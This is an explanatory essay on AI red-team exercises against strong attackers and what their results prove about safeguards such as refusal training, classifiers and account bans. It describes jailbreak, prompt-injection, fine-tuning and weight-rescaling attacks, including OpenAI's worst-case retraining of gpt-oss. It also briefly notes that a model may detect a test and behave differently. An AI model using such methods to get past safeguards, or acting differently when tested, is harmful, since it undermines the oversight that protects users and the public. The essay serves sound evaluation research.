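# What red-team exercises against a strong attacker can show about AI safeguards

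## What is a red-team exercise, and what makes its attacker strong?

A red-team exercise is a test in which people or programs attack a defence to find its weak points before a real attacker does. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers use these exercises to test the measures that keep chatbots from helping with crimes, or that keep AI agents (systems that act for a user, for instance by sending e-mail or changing files) from acting against that user. The attackers in these tests often know more about the defence than most real attackers, work on it for longer, or have better tools, and many defences fail against them. People disagree about how much such a failure should count against a defence. The answer depends on what made the test attacker strong and on what someone wants to conclude from the result.

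### Safeguards, jailbreaks and prompt injections

A safeguard is a measure that stops people from misusing an AI system or hijacking it. Developers usually combine several. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes such a combination for a hypothetical developer. Refusal training teaches the model to decline requests that could help with large-scale harm. Two separate filters, called classifiers, add further protection. One checks every request and rejects harmful ones, and the other checks the request together with the answer and blocks harmful answers. A user who keeps sending suspicious requests gets a suspension, then a warning and a ban, and in the worst cases a member of staff reports the user to the authorities. Identity checks make it harder for banned users to come back under another name. The developer also pays for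 reports of working attacks, and retrains the model and the filters every 24 hours on the attacks it has learned of.

In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, sorts safeguards by what they do. System safeguards stop an attacker who already has access from getting harmful behaviour out of the system, access safeguards stop an attacker from getting access, and maintenance safeguards keep the other two effective over time. A test that only puts an attacker in front of a model and its filters examines only the system safeguards.

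Most attacks on language models are either jailbreaks or prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and writes an input that gets the model to do what its safeguards should prevent. In a prompt injection, someone else plants instructions in material that the AI system will read, such as a web page or an e-mail, and the system follows them against the user's wishes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) draws this distinction and adds that jailbreaks are usually meant to produce content harmful to the public, while prompt injections are meant to harm particular people by leaking their data or deleting their files. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy written for the US standards agency NIST, also counts some attacks by the user as "prompt injection" and calls the planted kind "indirect prompt injection".

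The most important kind of jailbreak is a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most or all of the forbidden requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define it strictly, as a mechanical procedure, or one that anyone could carry out, that turns any question into an input that gets the answer an unprotected model would have given. Finding a universal jailbreak may take a lot of work, but the finder only has to do that work once.

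### Red teams and threat models

The name comes from American war games of the 1960s, in which a Blue Team played friendly forces and a Red Team played the enemy. The organisers of the Pentagon's Vietnam games chose players for their knowledge of the people they would represent. The practice later spread to computer security. In June 1997, for example, the National Security Agency played the red team against the US Defense Department in Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that included mock cyber attacks. Today a cybersecurity red team attacks an organisation's networks with the organisation's permission and reports what it finds. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the two sides first agree on rules of engagement, which set the scope of the attack, the legal protections and the kind of adversary the team will imitate.

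That last item is the threat model, a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, and what they know and can do. Clymer and colleagues define their attacker as a "novice actor", a lone individual with little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend, and they count an attempt only if this person works at it for more than two weeks. The AI Security Institute recommends that developers name the threat actors and assumptions when they state what a safeguard must achieve. Sinha and colleagues complain that AI red teams often leave the threat model implicit, or study the AI model alone and overlook easier routes to the same end, such as a web search.

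An overpowered attacker is a test attacker who has more knowledge, access, skill or resources than the attackers the safeguard is meant to stop, so nobody can say whether a test attacker was too strong without a threat model. A team of experts with a month to work is overpowered as a stand-in for the novice with $30,000, but may well be too weak as a stand-in for a foreign intelligence service.

Tests also differ in whether the attack is tailored to the defence. A static test uses a fixed set of attacks prepared without regard to the defence, often published prompts that worked on earlier models. In an adaptive attack, the attacker designs or adjusts the attack for the particular defence. Nasr and colleagues also criticise a common practice that falls between the two, in which researchers take a general-purpose attack program from earlier work and run it unchanged, with a small computing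 budget. The program searches for weaknesses, so the test is not static, but the researchers haven't adapted it to the defence.

### The parts of attacker strength

"Strong" is a loose word for an attacker, because at least seven things go into it and they need not rise together.

An attacker's knowledge of the defence is easy to confuse with its access to the model. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A "white-box" attacker holds the whole model and can compute how each change of input would alter its internal state. A second kind can only send inputs but sees the model's numerical scores for each possible next word, and a third sees only the finished text. Ordinary customers of a commercial chatbot usually have only the third level of access. Knowledge of the defence includes whether there is a filter, what it looks for and what examples its makers trained it on. Vassilev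 and colleagues class adaptive attacks as white-box, which suits a worst-case analysis. In practice, someone with only a chat window can read a public description of a filter and plan around it, while someone with a full copy of the model may not know what other checks surround it in use.

Skill is harder to grade, and it matters only if the attacker uses it. Clymer and colleagues propose that the developer choose contractors by their record of evading safeguards, pay them a bonus for success and drop those who do much worse than their peers. They would also exclude the company's shareholders, who gain if the product passes and goes on sale.

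Most attacks proceed by trial and error, so time and the number of queries both limit how many attempts an attacker can make. A test may last an afternoon, or it may go on for months, as Clymer and colleagues propose for systems already in use. Vassilev and colleagues warn that current evaluations may miss weaknesses that people with more time, resources or luck could exploit. An attacker who can make more attempts needs less luck. A method that works once in a thousand tries will probably fail for someone with ten tries, but it is nearly certain to work at least once for someone with ten thousand. With enough computing power, an attacker can also use programs to generate and score attempts far faster than a person can type them.

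Feedback is what the attacker learns after each try, and a small change in it can transform a test. Clymer and colleagues set out three arrangements for an exercise in which the team must extract specific harmful information:

- The team does not know the right answer and pays a heavy penalty for each wrong submission. This comes closest to the position of a real novice, who loses time by acting on bad information.
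- The team does not know the answer but may submit freely, perhaps once every five minutes, and learns its score each time. This is the arrangement they choose for their main example.
- The team knows the answer from the start, and so can see at once when the model is wrong and press it on that point.

Each arrangement in the list makes the attacker's job easier than the one before, although access, skill and time stay the same. A real attacker has no examiner to mark the model's answers, so even the middle arrangement gives the red team a considerable advantage over a real attacker.

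The last thing that makes a red-team attacker strong is freedom from the consequences of being caught, which test designers can grant without noticing. A real user who sets off an alarm may lose their account and, if the developer reports it, may face the police, while a red-team member loses nothing unless the rules of the exercise include a penalty.

An automated attack can have far more access and queries than a human attacker but much less skill. GCG, a well-known attack program, works with white-box access. Nasr and colleagues report that a standard run takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to work out a string of about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Few people who misuse a chatbot have anything like that access or that many tries. Yet the same researchers find that expert humans, who work by creative trial and error and often see only the model's text, routinely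 outdo existing automated attacks. A developer whose model withstands GCG has therefore learned rather little about whether it would withstand a clever person with a couple of days to try.

### Overpowered attackers and handicapped defenders

A test can also be unfavourable because part of the defence is missing. The defender is then handicapped, though the attacker may be quite ordinary. A handicapped defender and an overpowered attacker both make a safeguard more likely to fail, and reports of failures do not always distinguish between them. One way to tell is to compare the test with real use. The defender was handicapped if a real attacker would face a weaker defence in the test than in use. If the test attacker, moved to the real setting, would still have more to work with than real attackers do, the attacker was overpowered. Both can be true of the same test.

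Evaluators often handicap the defenders for sound practical reasons. Clymer and colleagues switch off account bans in their main evaluation, because a team that keeps losing its accounts spends less time looking for jailbreaks and produces erratic results. Instead, the system tells team members when it would have banned them and adds time to their score. To estimate how much time a ban should add, they use a second red team whose only task is to get past the identity checks. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, a short account of the same work, explains that evaluators test safeguards in parts and combine the results because testing them all at once is often impractical.

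A subtler handicap comes from the pace of the exercise. In the hypothetical deployment, the developer patches known attacks every 24 hours. A real misuser with a universal jailbreak could use only a few answers a day, because the rest of the project takes work outside the chat window, and so would get little from the jailbreak before it was patched. A red-team member with the same jailbreak could get through all the test requests in an afternoon, before any patch was made. Clymer and colleagues therefore apply patches during the exercise after every three fulfilled requests or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

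Nasr and colleagues tested each published defence by itself, which is the right way to find out whether that defence works. A company that runs the same defence behind filters and account bans has protections they didn't test. But testing a defence in isolation can also limit the attacker. Sinha and colleagues point out that real attackers target the weakest part of a system, which may be the ordinary software around the model, and a test confined to the model doesn't let them attack that software. They also note that proper controls can make a system secure even when its components are insecure, and that components which are each secure can be vulnerable when combined.

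### Three claims that a test may support

People run these tests to support different claims, and much of the disagreement over what a result means comes from sliding between them.

The strongest claim about a safeguard is that nobody can break it. Cryptographers make such claims, but always about a stated class of attackers, such as everyone whose computing power is below a certain bound. Nasr and colleagues work in this tradition. They deliberately give their attacker ample computing power because they want to know whether a defence is effective, not how hard it is to break, and they do not consider a day of computation on a cluster of processors a real barrier. They hold that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack of the general kind they describe defeats it.

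A more modest claim is that breaking the safeguard takes a certain amount of effort, which the exercise can measure. Clymer and colleagues record how many harmful requests each red-team member got the system to fulfil after each amount of time spent on evasion. This gives a curve rather than a pass-or-fail result, and it holds for attackers like those in the test.

The claim that matters most to the public is that the safeguard prevents a certain amount of harm in use. No red team can measure this directly, because it depends on people who are not in the room. Clymer and colleagues reach it through what they call an uplift model. Expected yearly harm is

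*R* = *a* · *D* · ∫ *p*(*t*) *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *a* is the number of attempts per year, *D* the damage from a successful one, *p*(*t*) the chance of success for someone who invests time *t*, and *f*(*t*) the distribution of the time that attackers are willing to invest. The safeguard enters only as delay. Suppose that a misuser of an unprotected model would make five useful requests a day, and so reach 100 requests in 20 days. If the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards for 100 requests takes 30 days, the misuser now needs 50 days to reach the same chance of success. The developer computes *R* with the protected system in use and subtracts the harm to expect if the system did not exist. The remainder is what the system adds. By the researchers' own account this is a toy model with highly uncertain inputs, and some of its assumptions are false, though a developer can choose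 them so as to err towards caution.

Suppose that a paid expert breaks a safeguard after 40 hours. This disproves the claims that nobody can break it and that breaking it takes an expert at least 100 hours, and it gives some support to the claim that a break takes at least 20. The result shows little about harm without facts from outside the test. If the likely misusers are novices who give up after an evening, the safeguard may be stopping nearly all of them. If the expert's method is universal and someone posts it online, the next person can break the safeguard in minutes. Even then, harm may not follow at once. In one simulation with illustrative numbers, Clymer and colleagues found that risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit after a universal jailbreak appeared, which would give the developer time to repair the safeguard or restrict access.

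## What does a win or a loss against a strong attacker tell us?

Developers who test a safeguard against an unusually strong attacker usually want to know whether it will hold against the weaker attackers it will face in use. If it holds in the test, it is often reasonable to conclude that it will hold against them too. But that conclusion depends on assumptions that test reports seldom state, and some of these can be false even when the test attacker was very strong.

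### From stronger attackers to weaker ones

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows:

1. The test attacker failed to break the safeguard.
2. The test attacker could carry out any attack that a real attacker could carry out.
3. If an attack within the test attacker's means would have worked, the test attacker would have found and used it.
4. The safeguard in use is at least as strong as the one in the test.
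5. Therefore no real attacker will break the safeguard.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true. Checking that the safeguard in use matches the one tested is mostly a matter of keeping track. They may no longer match if, for example, the company updates the model without repeating the test. The premises about what the test attacker could do, and would have done, are harder to establish.

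Attacker strength has several parts, so a team can be far ahead of a real attacker in most of them and behind in one. Suppose a team of machine-learning engineers has a huge computing budget but no laboratory experience. Unlike a biology student who has spent a summer failing at one step of a procedure, they don't know what to ask about that step and can't tell a useful answer from a plausible wrong one. OpenAI met a mild version of this problem in a worst-case test of one of its models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker whose computing budget could reach seven figures in dollars, but they list limited training data among the study's limitations. For cybersecurity, they had plenty of code-breaking puzzles but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software.

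A strong attacker may also never try an attack that they could carry out. Suppose an expert spends a month running automated searches against a chatbot's filter but never tries misspelling the forbidden question, because they assume somebody has already checked that. A teenager who is less capable in every respect might try it within five minutes and find an attack that the expert's test missed.

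In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text on certain dangerous topics from language models' training data, then tried to teach the finished models what they had missed. About 17 hours of further training on two powerful processors achieved little. But the same models answered well when the researchers put a passage containing the answer into the prompt. Someone who could only copy and paste would have succeeded where the better-equipped attack failed, although O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who already has the passage may not need the model.

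The same study compared filtering the training data with circuit breaking, a later round of training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful topics. Which defence did better depended on the attack. The models with filtered training data did better than the circuit-broken ones against a GCG-type automated search, which needs a full copy of the model, but worse against a prompt containing 16 worked examples. A developer who had tested only with the more demanding attack would have picked the defence that was weaker against the simple one.

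A test usually involves one strong team or a few, but a popular product faces many more attackers. If each of 1,000 weak attackers has a one in 200 chance of success, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99%. A single expert team could easily fail against the same safeguard, even with a far better chance than any one of the weak attackers.

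So the argument can't establish its conclusion with certainty. It can still justify more confidence in the safeguard, and we can calculate how much more.

### How far a result should move a belief

The calculation uses the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable a result is if one hypothesis is true than if its rival is. Multiplying the odds someone gave the hypothesis before the test by this ratio gives the odds they should give it afterwards.

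In this invented example, a safeguard is either poor, meaning that real attackers will often get through, or good, meaning that it will stop nearly all of them. A strong team breaks 99% of poor safeguards and 90% of good ones. A weak team breaks 60% of poor safeguards and 5% of good ones. The last column of the table gives the probability that the safeguard is poor after the test result is known, assuming poor and good were equally likely beforehand.

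| Result | Chance if poor | Chance if good | Likelihood ratio | Probability of "poor" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong team breaks it | 99% | 90% | 1.1 to 1 for "poor" | 52% |
| Strong team fails | 1% | 10% | 10 to 1 for "good" | 9% |
| Weak team breaks it | 60% | 5% | 12 to 1 for "poor" | 92% |
| Weak team fails | 40% | 95% | about 2.4 to 1 for "good" | 30% |

A break by the strong team is only slight evidence that a safeguard is poor, because that team breaks nearly everything. A break by the weak team is much stronger evidence. If a safeguard withstands the strong team, that is good evidence that it works, and withstanding the weak team shows much less.

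Safeguards rarely survive the strong team, so it is not necessarily the better choice for a tester who hopes to show that a safeguard is good. If the safeguard is equally likely to be good or poor at the start, the strong team breaks it 94.5% of the time, and the tester learns almost nothing from a break. Someone who guesses "poor" after every break and "good" after every survival would be right 54.5% of the time with the strong team, barely better than a coin toss, and 77.5% of the time with the weak one.

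Suppose a cautious developer will release the system only when the evidence favours "good" by at least 100 to 1. Surviving two campaigns by the strong team would meet that threshold, but only 1 in 100 good safeguards would do so. Surviving six campaigns by the weak team gives about 180 to 1, and 74% of good safeguards would manage it. These figures assume that the campaigns are independent, which would be false if six weak teams all tried the same things. They also assume that the percentages are right, and small errors in the strong team's percentages matter a lot. If the strong team breaks 95% of poor safeguards rather than 99%, surviving one of its campaigns favours "good" by only 2 to 1 instead of 10 to 1.

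In the extreme case, an attacker beats good and poor safeguards equally often. Both likelihood ratios are then exactly 1, so neither a break nor a survival is evidence about whether the safeguard is good or poor. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) considers a procedure that succeeds 90% of the time against safe and unsafe models alike, and concludes that the attack success rate is the wrong measure of a test's worth. That rate records how often the attacker beat the tested target. To interpret the result, a reader also needs to know how often the same attacker beats a sound target, which published reports rarely include.

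These ratios all compare the same two hypotheses, and a different pair would give different ratios. For example, any break refutes the claim that nobody can break the safeguard, but the safeguard may still be useful. Kaur similarly asks whether a model can produce a certain harmful output at all. A reproduced failure favours "it can" by 1/ε to 1, where ε is the probability that the procedure reports a failure that did not happen. If ε is 0.01, the ratio is 100 to 1. A clean result is only weak evidence that the model can't, because a model that produces the output very rarely would probably pass too.

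### What a clean result proves

When a safeguard survives every attempt, the natural question is how high its true failure rate could still be. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that all *n* fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for *p* gives the usual 95% upper bound:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

Kaur applies the formula to AdvBench, a widely used collection of 520 harmful requests. A model that refuses all 520 has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one failure in 174 requests. This result is informative about common failures but tells us little about rare ones, since a model that fails once in 1,000 requests would still have a 59% chance of refusing all 520.

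Likelihood ratios show the same thing. Suppose the failure rate is either 1% or 0.5%. A clean run of 520 favours the lower rate by nearly 14 to 1. Even a run with one failure favours it by about 7 to 1, because a 1% rate would produce about five failures on average. If the two rates are instead 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean run favours the lower rate by only 1.3 to 1, and a run with one failure favours the higher rate by about 1.5 to 1.

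The bound holds only for requests like those in the test, so it applies to real use only if real requests resemble them. It also assumes that the outcomes of different requests are independent. Test sets often contain many variants of one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the others. Kaur calculates that groups of 25 variants with a correlation of only 0.1 between their outcomes reduce the effective size of a test to about 29% of the number of requests in it. The 520 requests would then be equivalent to about 150 independent ones.

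Adaptive attacks violate the assumption of independence, because an expert who sends 100 probes chooses each one based on the answers to earlier ones. If the first idea fails, the next 20 probes may all be variations on it, and if one probe finds a weakness, the rest will build on it. Kaur therefore counts the whole campaign as a single trial. A second trial requires a different operator, or a different random seed if the attacker is a program, with no knowledge carried over from the first. She thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse her method in their own favour by counting adaptive probes as separate trials.

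If 500 independent probes all fail, the upper bound on a single probe's success rate is 0.6%. If five campaigns of 100 probes all fail, the number of probes is the same but *n* is 5, and the upper bound on a whole campaign's success rate is about 45%. The testers can't rule out that a sixth team of the same kind would have nearly an even chance of breaking the safeguard. One clean campaign excludes only a success rate above 95%. It would take 29 clean campaigns to bring the bound below 10%, and few developers run that many.

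Five clean campaigns by experts may be decisive if one knows the attackers well, even though they leave an upper bound of 45% on the success rate. Kaur gives the example of a campaign that succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. One clean campaign favours "acceptable" by 9 to 1, as much as about 4,400 clean fixed prompts would if the failure rates under the two hypotheses were 0.1% and 0.05%. Five clean campaigns favour it by 59,049 to 1. This is consistent with the upper bound, since 45% is far enough from both 10% and 90% to separate the two hypotheses. If the same campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five clean runs would favour "acceptable" by less than 8 to 1, which is weaker evidence than a single clean run by the more discriminating attacker.

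Interpreting a win or a loss depends on knowing how often the attacker beats a bad target, and the only way to find out is to test the attacker on one. Kaur calls this a positive control, and her version is a reference model known to have the dangerous capability. For a safeguard, the equivalent is a defence known to be weak. Without such a test, if the attackers fail, nobody can tell whether the safeguard was strong or the attackers lacked skill, had the wrong tools or performed below their usual standard. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable reference models, but almost none report the success rate on them.

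Measuring that rate well takes many campaigns. By the formula above, a team that breaks ten weak safeguards out of ten has shown, at 95% confidence, only that it breaks at least 74% of them. To establish the 99% rate in the invented example, it would have to win 299 campaigns out of 299. The 10-to-1 credit for surviving the strong team therefore depends on a rate that hardly anyone could verify. A weaker team's lower rate is easier to measure.

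Kaur acknowledges the limits of her paper, which is a preprint. The mathematics is elementary, and the bound for zero failures was already in the medical literature in 1983. She assumed the failure rates in her examples from sparse published estimates, and the success rates for campaigns are illustrative and don't describe any actual red team. The success rate against acceptable models is especially hard to estimate. Her negative results about harms too rare for any feasible test set to rule out hold only for roughly independent trials, and she leaves open whether adaptive attackers could find rare failures much more efficiently. A positive control can also mislead if the model under test detects the test and behaves differently from the reference model.

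### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download, run and retrain it. OpenAI can't put a filter in front of a downloaded copy or ban its user. A red team that only tried to talk the model out of its refusals would therefore have missed the risk of retraining. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues retrained the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, as a capable misuser might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

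Their imagined attacker has technical expertise, a large computing budget and good tools for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful answers. This attacker can collect specialist data but can't build a comparable model from scratch. The researchers used OpenAI's own training system, which few outsiders could match, and they note that assembling some of the biology data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have.

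A short round of training that rewarded compliance brought the model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero and left its general ability intact. The results still supported a separate claim, that the model lacked enough dangerous ability for the refusals to matter. OpenAI considers a model's capability in biology "High" if it gives novices meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat. Wallace and colleagues compared the retrained model with o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below that threshold.

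In biology, the retrained model scored one point higher than o3 on one of four internal tests and lower on the other three. It was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, although the researchers had made training data for exactly that skill. On four outside tests from SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average. In cybersecurity, the researchers trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, but its score on professional-level puzzles barely changed. In simulated networks where it had to chain several steps together, it solved nothing without hints from the researchers. They also tried having it imitate successful solutions and selecting among several attempts, but neither added more than four percentage points.

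OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this training did not bring the model to the High level in either field. The result supports the claim that someone with these methods, no more money and no better data would probably not have raised gpt-oss much above o3 on tests of this kind. It seems reasonable to infer that a lone novice with a small budget would do no better, at least as long as nobody better equipped retrains the model first and publishes the retrained version.

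The study's biology result deserves more trust than its cybersecurity result, for the reason that Kaur gives. On one set of long-form biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model beat the human experts, so the method could clearly bring out knowledge that the model already had. In cybersecurity it brought out almost nothing, and testing it on a model known to have hidden hacking skills would have helped to explain why. Wallace and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that the model had never refused these tasks and failed mostly through poor general habits, such as giving up too soon, which earlier training had already worked on at length. They also concede that the model might have done better with more elaborate tools, or with new training on the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

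The result also does not show that OpenAI's filtering of training data kept the model safe. The company had cut several biology-related data sets by about half. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model of similar general ability trained without that cut, and found no clear difference in biology.

The outside check was narrow. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the methods under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI reported adopting nine. METR judged that OpenAI had fully carried out five of the six recommendations it considered urgent. The sixth asked for clear criteria for the High level. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance but did not disclose them, so nobody outside the company can work out how much room was left below the High threshold. This makes the comparison with o3 less reassuring,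 because METR describes o3 as close to that threshold and above the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. METR also notes that the threat model excluded better-resourced actors, such as a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own purposes and then releases the result for others to build on.

### Filtered training data under a fixed budget

O'Brien and colleagues tested a safeguard that filters documents about a dangerous subject out of a model's training data. If a model never reads about the subject, an attacker may have no knowledge of it to recover. The researchers trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) from scratch, some on the full data and some on data without the documents a filter had flagged. The stricter filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. They used a public benchmark of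 biology questions as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge.

The researchers then retrained the models on scientific papers about the missing subjects, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Earlier defences for open-weight models had typically failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models stayed well behind the unfiltered one throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as the circuit-broken models. The experiment also had something like a positive control, because further training quickly undid circuit breaking, even when the training text was encyclopedia articles unrelated to biology.

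O'Brien and colleagues write that 10,000 steps of retraining is not very much in absolute terms, and that anyone who can run 100 steps could run thousands more for little extra cost. They suggest that the obstacle is good data, since the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make. They also say their attacks set only a lower limit on what the worst attack could achieve. In their tests, no defence withstood the combination of retraining and a prompt that contained the relevant passage. They could claim only that filtering held against this kind of retraining, at this scale, on models of this size.

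Even that claim has since become less certain. In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) rescaled the numbers inside two of the released models, one filtered and one not, before training them further. Rescaling leaves a model's answers exactly as they were and needs no data or training, but it changes how fast the model learns afterwards. The rescaled filtered model learned its training material about as well as the unfiltered one in the same number of steps, with an accuracy of 69.3% against 68.9%. Without rescaling, it had reached 58.5%. Rescaling could also slow learning. A rescaled version of the unfiltered model learned more slowly than the original filtered model, even though the unfiltered model had originally been trained on the full data.

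Rosati and colleagues call the earlier result an artefact of how the released models were written down. Their evidence is narrower than that claim. It comes from three runs of 293 steps each, against 10,000 steps in the original study, and on questions outside the training material the rescaled filtered model still scored lower than the unfiltered one (54% against 60%, with a spread of several points between runs). They did not compare filtering with circuit breaking, so filtering may well keep its advantage over that method. But the premise that a strong attacker would have found any attack within its means failed here. The original team had the models and the skill but didn't try the extra step, although it needs almost no resources.

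Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, agree that filtering training data resists retraining better than trying to remove knowledge afterwards, but their results leave it well short of a guarantee. When they filtered the data and also actively suppressed medical knowledge during the original training of a one-billion-parameter model, an attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text to restore the missing knowledge as after filtering alone.

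Results for models of biological sequences are harder to interpret. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a filtered model on data from 110 viruses and gave it a modest version of an ability that the filter should have prevented. The review concludes that filtering alone is not enough. It is less clear how much the filter had achieved. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that similar work on Evo 2, a model of genomes, had no unfiltered version for comparison, so nobody knows how well the model would have done if its makers had left the data in. The paper's team is therefore training protein models of several sizes with different amounts of filtering, and measuring how much computing it takes each one to recover the lost ability.

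## When does a successful break show that a safeguard is worthless?

A break by a team that beats nearly every defence barely changes the odds that the defence is poor. Some people would answer that the odds are beside the point: the team got through, so the safeguard doesn't work, and a safeguard that doesn't work is worth nothing. That argument has several premises that usually go unstated:

1. A strong test attacker broke the safeguard.
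2. Real attackers can do the same.
3. Some of them will.
4. What they obtain enables harm.
5. The effort that the safeguard demands of attackers prevents none of the harm.
6. Therefore the safeguard is worthless.

A safeguard's worth here means how much less harm happens with it than without it. If real attackers break the safeguard and cause harm with what they get, it is insufficient on its own. It is worthless only if the effort needed to break it also prevents no harm, and that is the hardest of these premises to defend.

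### Can real attackers do what the test attacker did?

Test attackers often have knowledge, skill and equipment that real ones lack, so their success may not carry over. Cryptographers, however, have long designed systems on the assumption that the attacker knows how they work. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a cipher that an army could use indefinitely. One of them, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy, so that the enemy can capture it without doing any damage. Only the key has to stay secret, and the correspondents must be able to memorise it and change it at will. Kerckhoffs reasoned that if many officers carried the code tables or cipher devices, the enemy might capture a set in any engagement.

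Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), also assumed that the enemy knows the system, an assumption he called "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder applied the same idea to computers in a 1975 paper, pages of which are reproduced in Levchenko's university course slides, *Principles* (2017). They thought it unrealistic to try to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret.

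The principle fits some AI safeguards better than others. Anyone can take apart an open-weight model, so its developer has to assume that attackers know everything about it. Attackers can't inspect a filter that runs on a company's own servers, so they have to work out its behaviour from the answers they get. In the paper that Levchenko reproduces, Saltzer and Schroeder concede that some people, especially in military security, would still keep designs secret, because secrecy may make penetration more expensive and raise the risk of detection. But secrecy may not help much. When Nasr and colleagues attacked a defence called MELON on one model, their program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked and 95% of the time with full information.

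Kerckhoffs's principle justifies giving a test attacker full knowledge of the defence, but not unusual skill or a large computing budget. The comparison with ciphers is also imperfect, because an attacker who knows exactly how a cipher works still lacks the key. A filter or a trained refusal has no key, so full knowledge is a harsher condition for it than for a cipher.

Attackers may not need a red team's skill and equipment for long, because attacks get easier and once one person finds a method, others can copy it. Kerckhoffs observed that an enemy who has solved one message can instantly read every later message in the same key. Shannon added that many ciphers built to resist every known method had led codebreakers to invent new methods. An attack that takes an expert a month today may take an amateur an afternoon next year. But this depends on the method. Some attacks work for only one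 request or stop working when the developer updates the model, and a red team that reports its findings privately doesn't give other attackers the method.

### Does a break lead to harm?

A safeguard that can be broken may still prevent misuse, because the people able to break it may not be the ones who want to misuse the model. This is more likely for a system that only a few dozen vetted people can use than for a popular product. Among millions of users, a few may well have both the skill and the intention, and someone with no harmful purpose may publish a method just to show it off.

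A successful attack in a test may also be far from causing harm. In one of the tests that Nasr and colleagues repeated, an attack succeeded if it made the model print a set phrase such as "Hacked". Printing the phrase harms nobody, though an attacker who can dictate a phrase can perhaps dictate a command as well. With prompt injection against an agent, the break itself can do the harm, as when the agent e-mails a private file to a stranger. After a jailbreak, the attacker usually still has to act on the answer. The answer may be wrong or no better than a textbook, and the attacker may fail at the practical work.

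This objection can undermine the safeguard it is meant to defend. If the model's answers would be useless to a misuser in any case, the safeguard had nothing to prevent and is worthless even if nobody can break it. A defense of the safeguard has to show that a misuser gets less from breaking it than from using an unprotected model. This is sometimes true, for instance when the trick that gets past a filter also garbles the answer. It cannot be true of a universal jailbreak in Clymer and colleagues' strict sense, which by definition gets the same answer as an unprotected model.

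### Does the effort prevent anything?

The best-known argument for imperfect defences long predates AI, and Kerckhoffs rejected it. Some authorities of his day held that wartime orders need to stay secret for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to solve is good enough, particularly if its users can change the key whenever they like. Kerckhoffs replied that many messages stay sensitive for longer, such as those from the commander of a besieged city to the army coming to relieve it. He also doubted that armies would reliably change keys during a long campaign, and if they didn't, one solution would open many messages.

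Kerckhoffs thought a delay of a few hours was too short, but his first requirement was only that a cipher be indecipherable in practice, even if it was not so mathematically. Shannon made the effort of breaking a cipher measurable. He defined a cipher's "work characteristic" as the average work, in hours of labour, needed to find the key from a given length of intercepted text. He thought a good practical cipher takes so much work to break that the enemy never finishes, or finishes only when the information is out of date.

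A safeguard's strength depends on how much work the easiest method of breaking it requires. In a simple substitution cipher, where each letter of the alphabet stands for another, there are about 4 × 10²⁶ possible keys. Shannon calculated that a machine trying a million keys a second would need trillions of years to find the right one. Yet people solve such ciphers with pencil and paper, because some letters are much more common than others. By his estimate, counting how often each letter appears in a 200-letter message reduces the number of possible keys by a factor of about 10¹². Designers therefore have to maximise the work that the easiest method requires, not just resist the standard methods. For the same reason, a red team's result gives only an upper limit on the break effort (the time, money, skill or number of queries needed to defeat a safeguard). If the team took ten hours, someone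 equally skilled with a better idea might take ten minutes.

Nasr and colleagues are stricter than Shannon, since they judge a defence without considering how much effort it took to break. They want the result to reflect the strength of the defence, not the limits of the attacker. This is sensible because researchers who test their own defences can make almost any of them look robust by choosing a weak attacker. Nasr and colleagues accept defences that rest on computation only if breaking them would take more than current technology can deliver, as with good ciphers.

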